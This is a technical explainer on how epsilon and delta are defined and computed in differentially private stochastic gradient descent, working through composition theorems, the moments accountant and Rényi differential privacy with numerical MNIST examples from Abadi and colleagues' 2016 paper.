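# How epsilon is computed and read in differentially private training (DP-SGD)

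## What epsilon and delta promise, and how noisy training provides it

A computation on personal data is differentially private if every result would have been almost as likely with any one person's data left out. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. It limits how much each training example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. Developers report the strength of the guarantee as two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), and smaller values mean more privacy.

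Aggregate results that look harmless can still expose a person. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. Someone can ask how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and subtract the second count from the first to learn whether X has the trait. A trained model is also an aggregate, and a far more detailed one. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016), which adapted DP-SGD to deep networks, cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system.

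Differential privacy limits only what an observer can learn because a particular person's data was included. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

### The inequality

Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a whole training run, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

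Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities come from M's random choices of which examples to sample and what noise to draw, not from uncertainty about the data. S can be any collection of results, such as all the models that complete a certain sentence with X's phone number. The factor e^ε limits how much one record can increase the probability that M's output is in S.

When ε = 1, e^ε ≈ 2.72, so an outcome with a 1% chance without X's record has at most a 2.72% chance with it, plus δ. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so an outcome with a 1% chance with X's record has at least a (1% − δ)/2.72 chance without it, or about 0.37% when δ is much smaller than 1%.

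The original definition had no δ, and the cap applied to every outcome, however improbable. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues added δ in *Our Data, Ourselves*, as a small extra term that allows rare outcomes to exceed the cap. Normally distributed noise needs that allowance, and the next calculation shows why. Typical values of δ are one in a hundred thousand or less. The choice of δ depends on the specific case, as does what counts as one record (an example, a text sequence, or everything from one person).

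There are two common ways for neighbouring datasets to differ. Under add/remove, D′ is D with one record added or taken away; Abadi and colleagues use this version, with an image and its label as the record. Under replacement, D′ has the same size as D but one record has different contents. Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2018), in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*, use that one. The same ε means different things in the two cases. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the inequality applies twice. Write D⁻ for the dataset without the record in question:

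Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D⁻) ∈ S) + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ) + δ.

Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so applying an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) twice gives a replacement guarantee of 2ε and (1 + e^ε)δ. For example, an add/remove guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a replacement guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = (1 + e²) × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Membership* when this matters. Add/remove fits an attacker who wants to know whether someone is in the data at all. Replacement fits an attacker who already knows that and wants to find out the person's label or diagnosis, because this means comparing two versions of the same record. Most software libraries compute ε under add/remove. When Pradhan and colleagues attacked trained models with replaced records, they measured more leakage than the add/remove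 ε permits, though no more than an ε calculated for replacement allows. An add/remove ε is therefore too optimistic a limit on what an attacker can learn about a known participant's attributes. The doubling rule is safe, but for DP-SGD a direct calculation under replacement usually gives a smaller ε.

### Privacy loss, and one noisy release

Epsilon is a cap on a quantity that varies from outcome to outcome. That quantity is the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under the two datasets:

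loss(o) = ln( Pr(M(D) = o) / Pr(M(D′) = o) ).

For continuous outcomes, the loss uses probability densities instead of probabilities. A loss of zero means the outcome is equally likely under both datasets. A loss of ln 2, about 0.69, means it is twice as likely under D as under D′. A negative loss means it is more likely under D′, even though D was the dataset used. The loss is random because the outcome is random.

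Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, connects this quantity to statistical testing. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an attacker who sees the output and tries to tell D from D′ can do no better than compute the loss and compare it with a threshold. The distribution of the loss therefore determines how well any such attack can work. If the loss never exceeds ε, the guarantee holds with δ = 0. If it exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds, but this condition is stricter than necessary. The exact condition gives an outcome with loss Z above ε a weight of only 1 − e^(ε−Z), so outcomes that slightly exceed ε add little to the required δ.

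For normal noise the whole distribution follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that a data holder wants to publish a number that one record can change by at most 1. That largest possible change is the number's sensitivity. The data holder adds noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, a procedure known as the Gaussian mechanism. In the worst case the true value is 1 under D and 0 under D′. If the published value is y, the ratio of the two bell curves at y gives

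loss(y) = (y² − (y − 1)²) / (2σ²) = (2y − 1) / (2σ²).

Under D, y is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The loss is a linear function of y, so it is also normal. Its mean is (2·1 − 1)/(2σ²) = 1/(2σ²), and its standard deviation is (2/(2σ²))·σ = 1/σ.

When σ = 4, the mean loss is 1/(2 × 16) = 1/32 ≈ 0.031, and the standard deviation is 1/4 = 0.25. At the mean loss, the published value is e^0.031 ≈ 1.03 times as likely with the record as without it, which is almost no evidence that the record was included. Two standard deviations above the mean, the loss is 0.031 + 0.5 = 0.531 and the ratio is about 1.7. Only about 2% of noise draws produce a larger loss.

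They can go arbitrarily far beyond it, though. A normal distribution has no upper end, so no finite ε covers every outcome, and this is why Gaussian noise needs a δ. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact relation. With sensitivity 1 the smallest valid δ is

δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

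For σ = 4 and ε = 1, Φ(−3.875) ≈ 5.33 × 10⁻⁵ and e · Φ(−4.125) ≈ 5.04 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is δ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. For the same noise and ε = 0.5, Φ(−1.875) ≈ 0.0304 and e^0.5 · Φ(−2.125) ≈ 0.0277, so δ ≈ 0.0027. The same release satisfies both (ε, δ) pairs. Because a single noise level corresponds to a whole curve of such pairs, an ε quoted without its δ does not identify a guarantee.

Many textbooks give a simpler rule, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. It is valid only for ε below 1, and Balle and Wang showed that σ cannot keep shrinking in proportion to 1/ε when ε is large. The rule also adds more noise than necessary. For ε just under 1 and δ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, it gives σ ≈ √(2 × 12.97) ≈ 5.1, but a σ of about 4 is enough.

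### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeats a simple operation. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the model's error fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD treats each of these updates as a noisy release. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, with N training examples, one step runs as follows:

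1. Sample a batch. Each example joins independently with probability q, so the batch holds qN examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size qN and move the parameters against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

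For example, when C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so step 3 divides it by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is less than C, so step 3 leaves it unchanged.

Without the clipping in step 3, the noise would not guarantee any privacy. The gradients of a deep network have no known upper limit, and a single odd example might produce one a thousand times longer than the rest. No fixed amount of noise can mask a contribution of unlimited size. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise on the scale of C can mask the change. Engineers also clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and in those cases they can usually average first and clip once. Doing that here would require much more noise, because one extreme example could reverse the whole average, and the noise would have to be as large as the average itself.

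C then does not affect the privacy calculation. The largest possible change is C and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio of noise to change is σ whatever C is. Measured in units of C, a step is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity 1 and noise standard deviation σ, which is why σ is called the noise multiplier. *Lap2* (2026) describes the same separation, in which the algorithm scales the noise variance by C² after the accounting and the accounting does not change. C still affects accuracy, since a low value distorts many gradients and a high one adds more noise. Some papers report the standard deviation of the noise itself, which must be divided by C to get σ.

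The number of parameters also drops out of the formulas. The sum is a vector with one coordinate per parameter, often millions, but the noise is equally strong in all directions, and an attacker looking for one example's gradient gains only from the component along that gradient. The noise in that component has standard deviation σC whatever the model's size. The formulas for a single number therefore still apply, with change measured by Euclidean distance.

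An invented example with qN = 1,000, C = 1 and σ = 4 shows how a model can learn through this much noise. After the division in step 5, one example shifts the average gradient by at most 1/1,000 = 0.001, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 4/1,000 = 0.004. If all thousand gradients point in the same direction, they can together shift the average by up to 1, which is 250 times the noise along that direction. The model can therefore learn what many examples share, even though the noise drowns out what only one of them contributes. Large models do lose some accuracy. With a million parameters, the noise vector has a total length of about √1,000,000 × 0.004 = 4, while the average gradient can be no longer than 1.

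All of this assumes add/remove neighbours. Under replacement, a gradient clipped to length C can be replaced by one of the same length pointing in the opposite direction, which changes the sum by 2C. For σ = 4 and an example that is certain to be in the batch, a change of 2 in units of C gives a mean loss of 2²/(2 × 16) = 0.125, four times the add/remove value, and a standard deviation of 2/4 = 0.5, twice the add/remove value.

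### What the later use of a model costs

Nothing computed from the noisy updates afterwards weakens the guarantee. This property is called post-processing. Let h be any function applied to the output of M. Then h(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outcomes that h maps into S. The inequality holds for every set of outcomes, including this one, so h(M(D)) satisfies it with the same ε and δ.

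The division and the parameter update in step 5 are post-processing, and so is any running average that the optimiser keeps of past noisy gradients. The finished model is post-processing of the full sequence of updates, and so is every answer it gives. *Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) states that, for models in general, queries to a released model use up no further privacy budget. A new computation on the raw data is not post-processing, so if a developer publishes the exact training error, computed from the original examples, the guarantee does not apply to that release.

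The guarantee also has to hold against a strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues assume one who knows the full training procedure, has the model's parameters and may even control every training record except the one being protected. The standard calculation also assumes the attacker can see every noisy update, not only the final model.

A privacy accountant computes the reported ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. It does not use the architecture, the learning rate or the content of the data. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) follows the usual routine with Opacus, a software library for DP-SGD. It fixes q, T and δ, varies σ, and computes ε for each setting.

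The ε of a whole training run is larger than the ε of a single round, because training releases hundreds or thousands of updates computed from the same set of records, and their privacy losses add up. Leaving each example out of most rounds reduces this total. An example has no influence on the gradient sum of a round it misses, and an attacker who does not know which rounds those were gets much weaker evidence from each update.

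## Handwritten digits, 2016: epsilon for ten thousand training steps

The usual way of computing ε for a whole training run goes back to 2016, when Abadi and colleagues trained small image classifiers with DP-SGD. Others had already added noise to gradients. Wang and colleagues describe a 2013 method that split the data into separate batches, so that each pass used every record only once. They also describe several later methods that sampled batches at random and added up the privacy loss with general-purpose theorems. The totals for deep networks were large. Abadi and colleagues cite a system by Shokri and Shmatikov whose total privacy loss per participant exceeded several thousand on a standard set of handwritten digits.

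"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" compares accounting methods with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. These values fit MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Batches of 600 images give q = 600/60,000 = 0.01. One pass over the training data, called an epoch, takes 100 steps, so 10,000 steps make 100 epochs. On average, each training image is used in 100 of the 10,000 updates.

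The ε for this run can be above 300 or as low as 1.26, depending on the method used to compute it. The noise and the trained model are the same either way, and a better method only gives a tighter bound on the privacy loss.

### Adding up the worst case of every step

Composition is the accumulation of privacy loss over many releases from the same data. The simplest rule for it is to add the losses of the steps. If the noise in each step is independent, the probability of a sequence of updates is the product of the probabilities of the single updates. The ratio of the sequence's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets is then also a product, so its logarithm, the privacy loss, is a sum. If no step can have a loss above ε′, T steps together cannot have a loss above Tε′.

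Under basic composition, T steps that are each (ε′, δ′)-differentially private have a total guarantee of (Tε′, Tδ′). Razaviyayn's *Trustworthy Machine Learning From an Optimization Lens* states the rule for procedures that depend on earlier results. Training needs that version because every gradient depends on the model that the previous noisy updates produced.

The rule requires an ε′ and a δ′ for a single step. Dividing the total δ of 10⁻⁵ equally among the 10,000 steps gives δ′ = 10⁻⁹. Random sampling multiplies δ by q = 0.01, so a step in which the record is certain to be in the batch can have δ₀ = 10⁻⁹/0.01 = 10⁻⁷.

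The textbook rule for Gaussian noise would give ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25 × 10⁷))/4 ≈ 1.43 for such a step, but that rule holds only below ε = 1. Steinke gives a simple formula that holds at any ε. With ρ = 1/(2σ²),

ε₀ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ₀)).

For σ = 4 the calculation is ρ = 1/32 = 0.03125 and ln(10⁷) ≈ 16.12, so ε₀ ≈ 0.031 + 2√0.504 ≈ 1.45.

This figure ignores the sampling, which gives an image only a 1% chance of being in any given batch. The amplification lemma converts that uncertainty into a smaller guarantee for the step:

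ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)), δ′ = qδ₀.

Since e^1.45 ≈ 4.26, ε′ ≈ ln(1 + 0.01 × 3.26) ≈ 0.0321. Over 10,000 steps, basic composition gives ε ≈ 321. Using Balle and Wang's exact Gaussian relation instead of Steinke's simpler formula lowers ε₀ to about 1.18, ε′ to about 0.0223 and the total to about 223. Neither total is a meaningful guarantee, because even a factor of e^223 places no practical limit on what an attacker could learn.

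The proof of the lemma is short when each record joins the batch independently, and Razaviyayn gives it in a few lines. Let D be the dataset without record x, let D⁺ be the dataset with it, and let p be the chance that the step's output lands in some set S under D. Under D⁺ there are two possibilities:

- With probability 1 − q the sampler leaves x out. The output then has exactly the distribution it has under D, so its chance of landing in S is p.
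- With probability q the sampler picks x. For every choice of the other members, the batch differs from an x-free batch by one record, so the chance is at most e^ε₀ · p + δ₀.

Weighting the two gives

Pr(output in S under D⁺) ≤ (1 − q)p + q(e^ε₀ · p + δ₀) = (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) · p + qδ₀.

The factor in front of p is e^ε′, and the last term is δ′. The opposite bound, on p in terms of the chance under D⁺, uses the same split and the fact that (1 − q + qe^ε₀)(1 − q + qe^(−ε₀)) is at least 1. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives a general method that recovers such results for several kinds of random sampling.

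When ε₀ is small, e^ε₀ − 1 is close to ε₀, so the lemma reduces to ε′ ≈ qε₀, the form many summaries quote. At ε₀ = 1.45, this approximation gives 0.0145, less than half the correct value of 0.0321.

### Why the total can grow with the square root of T

Basic composition assumes that the worst case happens at every step. Steinke shows how unlikely this is using Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise and gives a finite ε with δ = 0. Suppose a data holder publishes k numbers, each with its own Laplace noise, and one record raises each number by 1. The combined loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise draws are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for k = 100. The analysis must still count this outcome when δ = 0, and basic composition is then the best possible rule, but it can leave the outcome out when δ is positive.

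If the loss at each step always lies between −ε′ and ε′, its standard deviation is at most ε′. Its mean is much smaller, at most ε′²/2, because positive and negative losses nearly balance. The average of e^(−loss) always equals 1, so the loss can't be positive every time. Over T independent steps, the means add up to at most Tε′²/2. The variances also add up, so the standard deviation of the total loss is at most √T · ε′.

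With ε′ = 0.0223 and T = 10,000, the per-step caps on privacy loss add up to 223, but the mean of the total loss is at most 10,000 × 0.0223²/2 ≈ 2.5 and its standard deviation is at most 100 × 0.0223 ≈ 2.2. A total loss near 223 would be about a hundred standard deviations above the mean.

Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, turns this observation into a guarantee. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, quotes it in a form that allows each step its own δ′ and reserves a further δ″ for the tail of the total:

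ε = ε′ √(2T ln(1/δ″)) + Tε′(e^ε′ − 1), with δ = Tδ′ + δ″.

The first term grows with √T and the second with T, but the second term's multiplier is roughly ε′², so it stays small as long as √T · ε′ is small. Steinke also proves that the square root is unavoidable in general, because any private procedure that estimates k averages from a dataset of fixed size must have errors that grow about as fast as √k.

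For the MNIST setting, half of δ can go to the steps and half to the tail, so δ″ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁸. The calculation then has these stages:

1. The exact Gaussian relation gives ε₀ ≈ 1.22 for a step that is certain to include the record.
2. The amplification lemma gives ε′ ≈ 0.0235.
3. The first term is 0.0235 × √(20,000 × 12.2) ≈ 11.6.
4. The second term is 10,000 × 0.0235 × 0.0237 ≈ 5.6, for a total of about 17.

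Razaviyayn states a sharper version of the theorem, which divides the second term by e^ε′ + 1 (about 2) and brings the total to about 14.

Abadi and colleagues report 9.34 for this method but do not show their steps. Applying the textbook Gaussian rule outside its valid range gives ε₀ ≈ 1.46, and approximating ε′ as qε₀ gives about 0.0146. With these two shortcuts, the total is 7.2 + 2.1 ≈ 9.35, very close to their figure. For a run four times as long, the same calculation gives 24.28, and the paper reports 24.22. If they obtained their figures this way, the comparison favored the older method, and the improvement was larger than they reported.

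### Following the whole distribution of the loss

Advanced composition uses only two numbers about each step, ε′ and δ′, so its bound must hold for the worst procedure with those numbers, one whose loss is close to ε′ or −ε′ at nearly every step. The loss in a step of DP-SGD is usually much closer to zero. Abadi and colleagues' method, the moments accountant, gives a tighter bound because it uses the actual distribution of the loss.

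That distribution has a simple form. Measure the noisy gradient sum along the direction of the protected record's gradient, in units of the clipping norm C, and subtract what the other records contributed. Call the result z. Without the record, z is pure noise with the normal density μ₀ = N(0, σ²). With the record, z has mean 1 when the sampler picked it and mean 0 when it did not, so its density is the mixture

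μ = (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

Write r for the ratio of the two bell curves at z, which is e^((2z−1)/(2σ²)). The privacy loss of the step is then

loss(z) = ln(μ(z)/μ₀(z)) = ln(1 + q(r − 1)).

With σ = 4 and q = 0.01, one step reveals little about whether an image was in the training set. If z is 8, two standard deviations above zero, then r = e^(15/32) ≈ 1.60 and the loss is ln(1.006) ≈ 0.006. Without sampling, the loss would be 15/32 ≈ 0.47. At z = 16, four standard deviations above zero, the loss is still only about 0.016. The loss is never less than ln(0.99) ≈ −0.01, because r cannot fall below zero. A single update can be only weak evidence that an image was absent from the training set, because even an image in the set is left out of 99% of batches on average.

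The number of parameters still does not affect epsilon when records are sampled. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) prove this in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* by fixing which other records were sampled and considering only the direction of the protected record's gradient. A gradient shorter than C cannot reveal more than one of length C, since adding noise would make the longer one equally hard to detect.

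The total loss is a sum of 10,000 such terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal. However, the theorem's general error bound is too loose to justify computing ε from that normal distribution. The bound shrinks only like 1/√T, so for T = 10,000 it is about 0.01, a thousand times larger than the δ of 10⁻⁵. Steinke gives this as the reason for using exponential moments instead.

For a number λ > 0, the log-moment of a step is

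K(λ) = ln E[e^(λ · loss)],

where E is the average over the step's random outcome. A small λ gives nearly equal weight to all outcomes, and a large λ emphasises rare outcomes with a large loss.

Log-moments add up over steps. The total loss is the sum of the steps' losses, so e^(λ · total) is a product with one factor per step. If the steps were independent, the average of this product would be the product of the factors' averages, and its logarithm would be T · K(λ). Real training steps are not quite independent, since each depends on the model so far. Abadi and colleagues therefore take K(λ) as the largest value over every possible history and every pair of neighbouring datasets, which makes T · K(λ) an upper bound whatever happened earlier in the run.

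To get from moments to ε, they use Markov's inequality: a positive quantity with average m exceeds a value a with probability at most m/a. Applied to e^(λ · total), it gives

Pr(total loss ≥ ε) ≤ e^(T·K(λ) − λε).

If the right-hand side is δ, then the run is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Solving for ε gives

ε = (T·K(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

This holds for every λ, so the accountant computes ε for many values of λ and keeps the smallest. Abadi and colleagues computed K(λ) by numerical integration, once for adding the record and once for removing it, and found that λ up to 32 was enough for their runs. Mironov and colleagues later proved that the direction shown here, with the mixture in the numerator, is always the worse one, so one calculation per λ is enough.

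With this method Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26.

### The same calculation as Rényi differential privacy

Mironov recast the method as a privacy definition in its own right, Rényi differential privacy (RDP). For an order α above 1, the RDP of a step is

RDP(α) = ln E₀[(μ/μ₀)^α] / (α − 1),

where E₀ is the average over z drawn from μ₀. This is the log-moment in other units, because α = λ + 1 and RDP(α) = K(α − 1)/(α − 1). As α approaches 1, RDP becomes the average privacy loss. As α grows without limit it becomes the largest possible loss, which is the original ε with δ = 0. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a formal treatment in a proof assistant, covers the definition and its value for Gaussian noise.

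RDP values at the same α add up over steps, and the tail bound becomes

ε = RDP(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

In this form the whole calculation is possible by hand. The quantity to average is (1 + q(r − 1))^α, which expands to

1 + αq(r − 1) + (α(α − 1)/2) · q²(r − 1)² + …

Under μ₀ the average of r is exactly 1, so the term in q disappears. The average of r² is e^(1/σ²), so (r − 1)² has average e^(1/σ²) − 1. Dropping the later terms, using ln(1 + x) ≈ x and dividing by α − 1 leaves

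RDP(α) per step ≈ q²α(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2.

For the MNIST setting, the calculation is:

1. e^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.0645.
2. The cost per step is 0.0001 × 0.0645/2 × α ≈ 0.00000322α.
3. Over 10,000 steps this adds up to 0.0322α.
4. With ln(10⁵) ≈ 11.51, ε ≈ 0.0322α + 11.51/(α − 1).

As α increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. At α = 10 they are 0.32 and 1.28, which add up to 1.60. At α = 40 they are 1.29 and 0.30, which add up to about 1.59. The sum is smallest near α = 20, where 0.645 + 0.606 gives ε ≈ 1.25.

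The small gap from 1.26 comes from the terms that the expansion dropped. Mironov and colleagues give an exact finite sum for whole-number α. At α = 20, this sum raises the total RDP from 0.645 to 0.653, and ε becomes 1.259.

Sampling helps so much because the term in q vanishes. The RDP of a step therefore falls with the square of the sampling rate, while the amplification lemma, which works with a single pair (ε, δ), gives only a reduction in proportion to q. One step on the full dataset with Gaussian noise has RDP(α) = α/(2σ²), which is 0.03125α for σ = 4. The entire run of 10,000 steps on random 1% samples has almost the same RDP, 0.0322α, because Tq² = 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Without sampling, 10,000 steps would have an RDP of 312.5α, and the same minimisation would give ε ≈ 432.

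Advanced composition gives a much looser bound because it allows for more variation in the privacy loss at each step than there is. The standard deviation of that loss is about q√(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ≈ 0.0025, but advanced composition allows for one as large as ε′ ≈ 0.0235, about nine times as much.

The straight line 0.0322α is reliable only for moderate α. At high orders the dropped terms grow very fast, because they contain factors like e^(k²/(2σ²)) for k up to α. Wang and colleagues studied a closely related kind of sampling and found that this rapid growth begins roughly where q · α · e^(R(α)) reaches 1, with R(α) the RDP of the same step without sampling. In this setting that happens near α = 34, safely above the best α of 20. With less noise or a higher sampling rate it happens at a lower α, and a hand calculation may then greatly underestimate the privacy loss.

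### How a looser formula inflates epsilon

Working through the moment bound printed in the 2016 paper by hand does not give 1.26. By the paper's lemma, K(λ) is at most q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²), apart from a smaller remainder. In RDP terms, this is q²α/((1 − q)σ²) per step. The lemma in effect replaces (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 with 1/σ², which is safe for σ ≥ 1. For σ = 4, these are 0.032 and 0.0625, so the per-step bound nearly doubles.

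Abadi and colleagues used the lemma to prove a theorem about how ε scales, but computed their figures by integration. Mironov and colleagues later proved another closed formula, 2q²α/σ², which holds under explicit conditions on q, σ and α and has no unspecified remainder. This setting meets those conditions, but the formula gives an even larger ε.

| Cost per step | Total over 10,000 steps (calculation) | Best α | ε (calculation) |
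|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum, Mironov and colleagues | 0.653 at α = 20 | 20 | 1.26 |
| q²α(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 | 0.032α | 20 | 1.25 |
| q²α/((1 − q)σ²), Abadi and colleagues' lemma without its remainder | 0.063α | 15 | 1.77 |
| 2q²α/σ², Mironov and colleagues | 0.125α | 11 | 2.53 |

All four rows describe the same training run. An ε of 1.77 or 2.53 comes from a less precise formula and does not mean that the model leaks more. The second row is an approximation and lies slightly below the exact value, so it is useful for checking a reported figure but does not prove a guarantee.

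The conversion from RDP to ε also loosens the bound somewhat. *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking* (2026) calls Mironov's formula transparent but not tight, and newer accountants give a smaller ε for the same run.

Converting to a single pair (ε, δ) also discards information. Mironov shows that if an event has probability p without the record, its probability with the record is at most (e^RDP(α) · p)^((α−1)/α). For a one-in-a-million event (p = 10⁻⁶), with α = 20 and a total RDP of 0.653, this bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The pair ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a looser bound of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. Most of that second bound is δ, which would also allow a procedure to expose a record completely once in 100,000 runs, something the RDP bound rules out.

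### What doubling T, q or σ does

The minimisation over α has a general solution, which makes it easy to see how each setting affects ε. Write c = Tq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 for the total cost per unit of α. The best α is 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/c), and

ε ≈ c + 2√(c · ln(1/δ)).

In the example c is 0.0322, so the square root accounts for nearly all of ε. When σ is well above 1, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the formula simplifies to

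ε ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/σ.

The calculation for the example is 0.01 × √(20,000 × 11.51)/4 ≈ 1.20. The result depends on q, T, δ and σ in the same way as in the main theorem of Abadi and colleagues, which does not specify the constant. They note that advanced composition would require about √ln(T/δ) times as much noise, which for this run is √ln(10⁹) ≈ 4.6 times as much.

The following values all come from the formula with c, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

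| Setting | c | ε (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 | 0.0322 | 1.25 |
| T doubled to 20,000 | 0.0645 | 1.79 |
| q doubled to 0.02, same T | 0.129 | 2.57 |
| q doubled to 0.02, T halved to 5,000 | 0.0645 | 1.79 |
| σ doubled to 8 | 0.0079 | 0.61 |
| T quadrupled to 40,000 | 0.129 | 2.57 |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies ε by about 1.4. Doubling the sampling rate roughly doubles ε, and doubling the noise roughly halves it. The fourth row is the fairer comparison for choosing a batch size because it keeps the number of epochs fixed. In that row, doubling the batch size multiplies ε by about 1.4, but it also halves the noise in the average gradient.

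The last row corresponds to 400 epochs, for which Abadi and colleagues report an ε of 2.55, about 1% below the calculated value. Their figure for advanced composition is 24.22. Quadrupling the length of training roughly doubles ε under the moments accountant, from 1.26 to 2.55, but multiplies it by 2.6 under advanced composition. The reconstruction of the advanced composition figure suggests that this is because its √T term only doubles, from 7.2 to about 15, while the term that grows with T rises from 2.1 to 9.3.

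The formula can also be used to find how many training steps a privacy budget allows. For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, √c = √(11.51 + 2) − √11.51 ≈ 0.283, so c ≈ 0.080. At q = 0.01 and σ = 4, each step adds 0.00000322 to c, so the budget allows about 24,800 steps, or nearly 250 epochs.

### What the trained models achieved

Abadi and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units for the MNIST experiments. They first reduced each image from 784 pixel values to 60 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Without privacy protection, the network reached 98.3% accuracy on the test images after about 100 epochs.

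The private models used σ = 8, 4 and 2, all with batches of 600 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Test accuracy was 90% at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. Compared with the non-private model, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points under the strongest protection (ε = 0.5) and by little more than one under the weakest (ε = 8). Training accuracy stayed close to test accuracy, which fits the idea that the models learned little that was specific to single examples.

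The ε of 1.26 covers 10,000 steps that each make one noisy release, so it does not apply to any of these models. The principal component analysis also used the private images, so it needed noise and added to the privacy loss. The team clipped the gradient of each layer separately, and their accountant sums the privacy loss over layers. If two layers each receive noise with σ = 4, each step adds about twice as much privacy loss as in the example, and by the formula above 100 epochs would give ε ≈ 1.79 before counting the initial analysis. The code also formed batches by shuffling the images, although the calculation assumes that each image joins each batch independently.

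CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, was harder. Accuracy was 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% for the same approach without noise. These results relied on early layers taken from a model trained on a similar collection, CIFAR-100, which the team treated as public. Those layers added nothing to ε, and only the later ones needed private training.

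An ε computed from σ, q, T and δ covers one run with settings chosen in advance, but Abadi and colleagues tried up to a hundred combinations of settings. The most cautious method adds up the privacy loss from every trial. For a hundred runs like the example, c would be 3.22, giving ε ≈ 3.22 + 2√(3.22 × 11.51) ≈ 15.4. Abadi and colleagues instead cite a theorem by Gupta and colleagues for the case where the developer releases only a model that performs well. They estimate that it would let a developer try 6,700 settings with a privacy loss of ε = 4 for the validation set, the separate examples used to compare the models.

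## The same run recomputed with exact accountants

The moments accountant gives a valid ε of 1.26 for the MNIST run (q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000, δ = 10⁻⁵), but the same run also satisfies ε ≈ 0.95. Newer accountants compute this tighter bound from the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments.

### What the tail bound gives away

The moments and their sum over the steps are exact. The overestimate comes at the end, when Markov's inequality converts a moment into a bound on a tail probability. For ε = 1.26, the inequality bounds the probability of a privacy loss above ε at 10⁻⁵, but the actual probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ by the normal approximation described below.

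The bound also gives full weight to every outcome whose privacy loss Z exceeds ε. The exact weight is 1 − e^(ε−Z), which averages only about 5% here. The run therefore satisfies ε = 1.26 with a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ (calculation), about 300 times smaller than the δ in the guarantee.

A better conversion recovers part of this. For any order α, the weight 1 − e^(ε−Z) is never larger than (1/α)(1 − 1/α)^(α−1) · e^((α−1)(Z−ε)). Averaging both sides over the outcomes and solving for ε gives

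ε = RDP(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(α)/(α − 1).

The first two terms are the old formula, and the last two are negative. For the MNIST run, the best whole-number order is α = 17, which gives ε ≈ 0.554 + 0.720 − 0.061 − 0.177 ≈ 1.04.

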